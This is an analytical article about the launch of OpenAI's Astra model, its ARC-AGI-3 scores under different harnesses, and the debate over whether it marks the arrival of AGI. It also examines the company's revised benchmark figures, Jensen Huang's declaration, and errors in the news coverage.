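Marcus ended his post by challenging Brockman's claim. He wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on any of ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As far as Marcus knew when Astra came out, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The full list is in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread by gleem. Some tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film without making anything up. Others include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code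 for a non-expert, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three require work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize.

One task close to ARC-AGI-3 is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's score makes an AI's success at this look much more likely than it did in 2024. But most video games move in real time and have far more detailed images than ARC-AGI-3's 16-colour grid.

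*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop a definition of AGI, and Forrester complains that he then shifted the debate to these tasks, several of which it says look more like superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair. All but seven of the tasks require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality, so an AI would have to produce such work to complete eight, and most people never could.

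The complaint about timing is wrong, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks in 2024, before the definition came out in 2025. They also said from the start that the criteria covered both AGI and intelligence matching that of leading humans. So failing the bet wouldn't show that Astra isn't AGI, but the easier tasks are still a reasonable challenge to someone who believes AGI is here.

### A score and a category

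Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that a high score can establish strong performance on the benchmark, but can't by itself establish that a system has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". This objection would apply even if ARC-AGI-3 were a much broader test. She thinks the hype around Astra moves far too quickly from particular tests to talk of an AGI era.

Johnson's argument depends on the idea of a construct, the underlying quality that a test is supposed to measure. A thermometer is useful because people agree on what temperature is and how the height of the mercury relates to it. Johnson thinks AGI has no construct stable enough to measure in this way. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", which a better benchmark would not solve.

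This is a strong reason not to treat 99.9% as a finding that AGI has arrived, but a weaker reason to say that it hasn't. Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without such a definition, there is no firmer basis for denying that Astra is AGI than for claiming that it is. One can also fix a definition and assess Astra against it, as ARC Prize did.

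Her words "by itself" leave room for another reply, which is that people rarely rely on one test to judge intelligence anyway.

### The best case for the claim

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made that reply in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra came out. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), concluded that by reasonable standards the language models of the time were already AGI.

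The argument starts from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and removes requirements that no individual human meets. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, AGI doesn't need perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or superintelligence. It does need breadth, meaning abilities across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields.

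Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what is needed to pass the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that leading models had met the first two levels, and thought it unfair to demand the third from a machine when nobody demands it from ordinary people.

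They also argued that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour alone. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the key sentence: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." On this approach, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score adds to the evidence from mathematics, programming and conversation, and doesn't have to prove anything by itself. It covers the ability to learn something new, which the earlier evidence covered badly.

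That is a good argument, and probably the best way for a supporter of Brockman's claim to use the score. But if Chen and colleagues are right, AGI had arrived by February, when models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score would then confirm that AGI already existed, and Astra could not be the model that brought it about.

Chen and colleagues also reject learning efficiency, which the test measures, as a requirement for general intelligence. They answer the objection that language models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to learn as efficiently as a human, so the slower learner may not qualify. A person who cites both the comment and the score as evidence of AGI is combining two standards, only one of which requires fast learning.

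#### Objections to the comment

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered in the comments on Daily Nous that behaviour isn't enough to establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could give the right reply to every typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we can reasonably take into account that a human brain produced the answer, but we know that a language model came about in a quite different way.

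ARC Prize has a program that works like a small version of Maudlin's look-up table. It scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves. Replaying moves can't work on the hidden games as long as they stay hidden, so Astra's score on those games, together with the notes from s5i5, makes a look-up table a poor explanation of its behaviour. This evidence doesn't answer Maudlin's deeper point that two systems can give the same output in very different ways.

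Will Conner, another commenter, suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues deny that it does, comparing a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when someone asks. ARC-AGI-3 falls between forming goals and only responding to requests, because Astra had to discover each game's goal without being told it, but the designers had set that goal and Astra's prompt told it to win.

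Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that models agree with people in their answers but behave differently when the evidence is uncertain. In one experiment, people and language models often gave news sources matching reliability ratings. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input warned of the uncertainty.

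Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at max effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, Sol. This rate is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. An employee who bluffed half the time when stumped would still seem clever in many conversations, but would need a lot of supervision.

#### Forrester's criteria

Forrester's argument is stronger because it set its criteria in August 2025, over a year before Astra. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages and judged that Astra had reached the lowest, "competent".

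Astra qualifies mainly because that stage has low requirements. Forrester requires the system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which seems an odd thing to call general. It found that Astra's learning lasts only one session and that its collaboration is weak. As evidence that Astra can build tools, Forrester cites the software libraries it wrote while playing, but Astra wrote them in PRO-LONG, the setup that let it run code, and neither headline score came from that setup. Forrester set its criteria beforehand, which makes its verdict more honest than one fitted to the result, but that isn't evidence that Astra is more general.

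### Astra's results on other tests

If Astra could learn any skill as efficiently as people, we would expect it to improve on Sol almost everywhere. OpenAI's launch tables show much more uneven results. The table below uses those figures, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which comes from the Standard harness so that all three models have the same setup for that test.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Best Claude model |
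|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 62.7% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| LifeSciBench | 60.3% | 59.9% | no result |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | no result | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra made very large gains on scientific work at a computer's command line and large gains in advanced mathematics, but it barely improved on LifeSciBench, which tests questions about the life sciences. Three Claude models beat it on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects and one of the broadest of these tests. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, were too close to the maximum to show much. Marcus's guess that Astra would do best where answers are easy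 to check fits the mathematics results, but the results on LifeSciBench and Humanity's Last Exam show that it isn't the whole explanation.

The Intelligence Index gives the most striking comparison because it combines many tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. Sol and Astra are 55 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but only 0.3 points apart on the index. Whatever made Astra so much better at unfamiliar games hardly affected this broad average. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces the firm's launch-day summary, which calls the two models' performance on the index "similar".

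On 4 September, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, added tests of long office projects and professional documents, and gave more weight to private questions that companies can't train on. On this version, Astra led Sol by four points and ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.1.

Within days Artificial Analysis revised the index again, introducing a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and AutomationBench-AA, its version of the business workflow test. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the revised index, and Sol scored 47. Astra leads on both new tests, which have weights of 10% and 5% and account for a little over two points of its six-point lead over Sol.

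So in less than a week, without any change to the model, Astra went from fourth among the six models in OpenAI's table to joint first, and its lead over Sol grew from almost nothing to six points. There's no sign that Artificial Analysis wanted to favour OpenAI, as it had planned the changes for months, and harder tests with more private questions are an improvement. But a general score depends on which tests are averaged, and here two sensible selections gave quite different results for the same model.

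Nearly everyone in the argument about AGI accepts that Astra learned ARC Prize's games very well. They disagree about which other tasks a system must handle to count as general, and whether it must learn them quickly, perform them reliably or just be able to do them. Earlier models had already passed the list of tasks that Chen and colleagues chose, while Knoop's list includes inventions that few people have ever made. Astra's score on 55 hidden games is good evidence of how it would do on another such game, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on tasks unlike these games.

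## How news outlets and industry figures responded

On launch day, Fried and Franzen both quoted Brockman's closing line in their headlines. WorldPing's *GPT-6 Astra Is Here*, a page of news briefs, lists headlines from two other large outlets. Wired wrote that OpenAI thinks Astra "May Kick Off the AGI Era", while The Verge wrote outright that the model had "entered the AGI era". Siegler predicted the same day that every headline would be Brockman's quotation, and he was nearly right.

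The ARC-AGI-3 scores got less attention. Fried's report doesn't mention the test, which means many people read about the AGI era without learning of either score.

### Which score the early reports gave

OpenAI sent reporters a draft of its launch post under embargo, which listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. Franzen used that figure but warned that, according to OpenAI's evaluation notes, Astra ran in the company's own harness, while other models may have run in different ones. He also described an Nvidia system that had solved all 25 public games in August, as an example of how much the software around a model can add. His report went up at 2 p.m. Eastern time, when OpenAI had planned to publish its own post, so the problem with the comparison was public from the start.

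Buntz gave both scores on 3 September and put 62.7% in his headline. He also explained correctly how the two setups differed.

Some of the next day's coverage was less careful. TechRepublic cited the 99.9% score as support for Brockman's confidence and compared that score with 48% for an average human tester. But the 48% is OpenAI's own estimate, and the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* gave neither score but said that Astra had reached human parity on the test, which gave Brockman's claim "more support than such claims usually get". It didn't mention that this result depended on the adapter, but it did make clear that ARC Prize ran the test and that Brockman was an interested party.

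The New Stack's headline of 4 September still had the draft's 98.6%, according to the aggregator ClawBeat. ClawBeat's automated summary describes the site's cookie notice instead of the article.

Forlini (2026) reported both scores that evening in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The table lists these reports alongside two later ones.

| Date | Report | ARC-AGI-3 result |
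|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Fried | none |
| 3 September | Franzen | 98.6%, with a warning about the harness |
| 3 September | Buntz | 62.7% and 99.9% |
| 4 September | TechRepublic | 99.9% |
| 4 September | The Next Web | "human parity", no score |
| 4 September | Forlini | 63% and 99.9% |
| 6 September | TNW (The Next Web) | 62.7% and 99.9% |
| 28 October | EconoTimes | 62.7% and 99.9% |

### AGI as a marketing term

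Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, responded to the claim on launch day without discussing the scores. He argued that nobody had ever agreed on a definition of AGI, not even Microsoft and OpenAI when a contract between them depended on it. He concluded that AGI had become "a marketing term" and that Brockman was using it as one, and joked that there was no downside to doing so.

He then said that declaring AGI at a product launch wrongly suggests the whole world will change overnight, and he expected such proclamations to add to the backlash against AI. He asked why, if AGI is here, his computer still can't automatically get his mother home from the airport. The progress impressed him, but he thought the declaration undercut it. He considered earlier models' role in supervising Astra's training arguably far more important, because it might lead to AI that speeds up its own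 development.

Siegler's reading had some support from inside OpenAI. Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier, according to the news report summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. But the reading explains why the line was useful to OpenAI better than it explains what Brockman believes. He has talked about building AGI since the company's early years, and he may believe the claim even if it is also a slogan.

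Bauschard took the line more seriously. He called it a historical claim, meaning that Brockman was naming a period people may recognise only in retrospect, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. He compared it to the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked many of today's features. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because the first smartphone was already a smartphone, which would imply that Astra is already AGI. Bauschard doesn't think the evidence proves this, and his own verdict was "Proto-AGI".

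The newsletter Tech Trenches focused more on what OpenAI had left out. It acknowledged that some of Astra's gains were large, but thought the missing GDPval result was the omission most worth asking about, given that the company was welcoming people to the AGI era.

### The figures OpenAI revised

OpenAI changed several numbers in its launch post after publishing it. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page.

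OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then took it down. At 3:32 p.m. the company posted a link on X that returned an error, and a link Altman posted at 3:50 p.m. also failed for many people. OpenAI first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing software, then that it was an internet outage. It eventually said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

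When the post came back, results on five tests had changed, and some of them changed again over the next day.

| Test | Model | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% |
| | Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| | Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
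| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |

OpenAI had already changed the ARC-AGI-3 score, which was not one of the five, from 98.6% to 99.9% between the embargoed draft and the published post. ARC Prize measured both scores with the Provider Adapter at different levels of reasoning effort, so the change followed OpenAI's stated rule of reporting each model's best score.

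The change on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, favored Astra the most. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 before settling at 14.6. Copies of OpenAI's table therefore show different scores for Fable 5.1, depending on when someone saved them.

The changes to three tests favoured Astra and the changes to the other two favoured its competitors or its predecessor, so TNW's conclusion that the pattern "runs mostly one way" is too strong. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score, for example, made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI told Fortune that it might reverse that change, because Sol's higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. By the time Forlini's article came out, she found only one of Astra's own scores still higher than in the first version, the coding score, which was up 0.2 points.

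A spokesperson said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. That could explain most of the table, but it explains less well why the hallucination rate halved and then doubled again in little more than a day.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that this can be done very quickly and is better for a company's marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is statistical noise.

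Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model version, settings and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score. This seems like the right remedy whether or not OpenAI was benchmaxxing, and it would have required only a few footnotes.

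### The Next Web's correction

On 6 September, TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. It said a follow-up article had described human parity on the same basis. TNW wrote that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which was still an enormous jump.

TNW reported that Knoop, a founder of ARC Prize, had written that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". It also reported that Chollet, another founder, had given the Standard score as 66% in a post, but it preferred the 62.7% in the foundation's published table.

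But the article made new mistakes. It opened by stating that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. OpenAI had made no such declaration, and in the reported quotations Brockman didn't base his claim on the score.

It made another mismatched comparison when it wrote that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Franzen's report makes clear that Nvidia's system cleared the 25 public games. The 30.2% is an official score, which ARC Prize measures on hidden games. The harness may well have helped a lot, but these two figures don't show how much.

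The worst error was in the TNW article's description, the short text that a search engine or social network may display under a headline. It reads as though ARC Prize had scored Astra twice and "then revised five metrics after launch", but OpenAI made those revisions. Anyone who saw only the description could conclude that ARC Prize had altered its own results.

### Jensen Huang's declaration

Late on the same Sunday, 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The post had more than 10 million views by Monday morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

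This went further than anything Brockman had said, because Huang didn't call it a personal opinion, leave the decision to users or suggest that historians might one day agree. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* made the two claims sound more alike by reporting that Huang had declared the arrival of the AGI era, a phrase closer to Brockman's.

Huang was replying in agreement to Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data centre builder Crusoe and had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra's training run, and Huang promised another 400,000 in his post. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Both men therefore stood to gain if people believed them.

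Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Fortune). TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded like he was just trying to sell more chips. The head of a cryptocurrency company called him the "most credible referee", though Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and owns part of it.

Huang's earlier statements undermine his claim more than his incentives do. He had already said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March that AGI had arrived, and it can't have arrived both then and with Astra. He at least gave a criterion then, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he didn't mention it in his September post. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that an AI building such a company was still hypothetical.

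The size of the training run also caused confusion. Huang first wrote that OpenAI had used 300,000 chips, then deleted the post and wrote "100K+". The Next Web pointed out that his wording could also mean 100,000 racks of 72 chips each, or 7.2 million chips, though it thought this very unlikely. Aidan Clark had told reporters three days earlier that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs.

#### Investors

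When US markets reopened on Tuesday after Labor Day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria thought investors were responding to Astra by buying the companies most exposed to OpenAI and selling Nvidia to pay for them. If he was right, they were betting on OpenAI's lead over its competitors, which they could do without believing in AGI.

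Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI because they reflect too many things. He prefers real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about a point. If investors expected AGI to raise growth to 10%, real rates should be near 10%. They were nowhere near that level, and Astra hardly moved them.

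This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect an economic explosion. It is weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI, because an AI could match a typical person's abilities and still take years to change the economy. Halperin said that AGI had not arrived, and described having to supervise a model for three hours while it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That model was GPT-5.6, so the story isn't evidence about Astra.

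### OpenAI's staff and its competitors

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Altman shared the essay and called it important.

The Next Web took Pachocki's essay as a sign that OpenAI had become less sure about AGI over the weekend. That doesn't follow, since by the outlet's own summary the essay was about how fast to proceed, and someone who thought AGI had just arrived would have more reason to urge caution. The outlet also noted, more persuasively, that OpenAI's official account never called Astra AGI and listed benchmarks in its launch posts instead.

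Fried noted that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that week, but she quoted none of them on Brockman's claim. Forrester applied its "competent AGI" label to "Astra, or Claude Fable, in the right harness", which would mean that OpenAI is not the only company to have reached this grade of AGI.

### Errors in the coverage

ARC Prize's launch-day report is enough to correct most of the mistakes about the scores.

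- The 99.9% is not an unconfirmed figure from OpenAI. ARC Prize ran the test and published the result, but Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’ after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* listed it under OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI contributed to this confusion. Kamradt's endorsement refers to "our" human baseline, meaning ARC Prize's, but the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post translates this as a baseline set by OpenAI. It also turns the best model his team had tested into the best model OpenAI had tested.
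- The adapter did not give Astra extra tools, as readers might infer from Forlini, who called it a "particularly powerful harness" and explained a harness as a set of tools for completing tasks. It only changed what carried over between requests.
- The score is not 99.99%, the figure that Forlini and TNW both gave for OpenAI's live post. OpenAI's opening paragraph and ARC Prize's report both have 99.9%.

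Other mistakes concern AGI itself. On 4 September, the Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI claims Astra marks the arrival of AGI, but this was Brockman's personal opinion, not the company's declaration. In its article on Huang, The Next Web wrote that Brockman had used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gave as "systems generally smarter than humans". That wording comes from OpenAI's other definition, and the published quotations from the briefing contain neither definition.

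Roytburg used the ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage's bet to illustrate a definition of AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult. She listed writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things such an adult can do, though hardly any can.

By late October, EconoTimes had published a short, mostly accurate account. It credited both scores to ARC Prize, gave the reasoning effort and cost of each run, and explained that the scores came from different setups. It made one small error, implying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in the run that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize took that figure from the run at max effort, which scored 98.6%, though its own summary makes the mistake easy to make.
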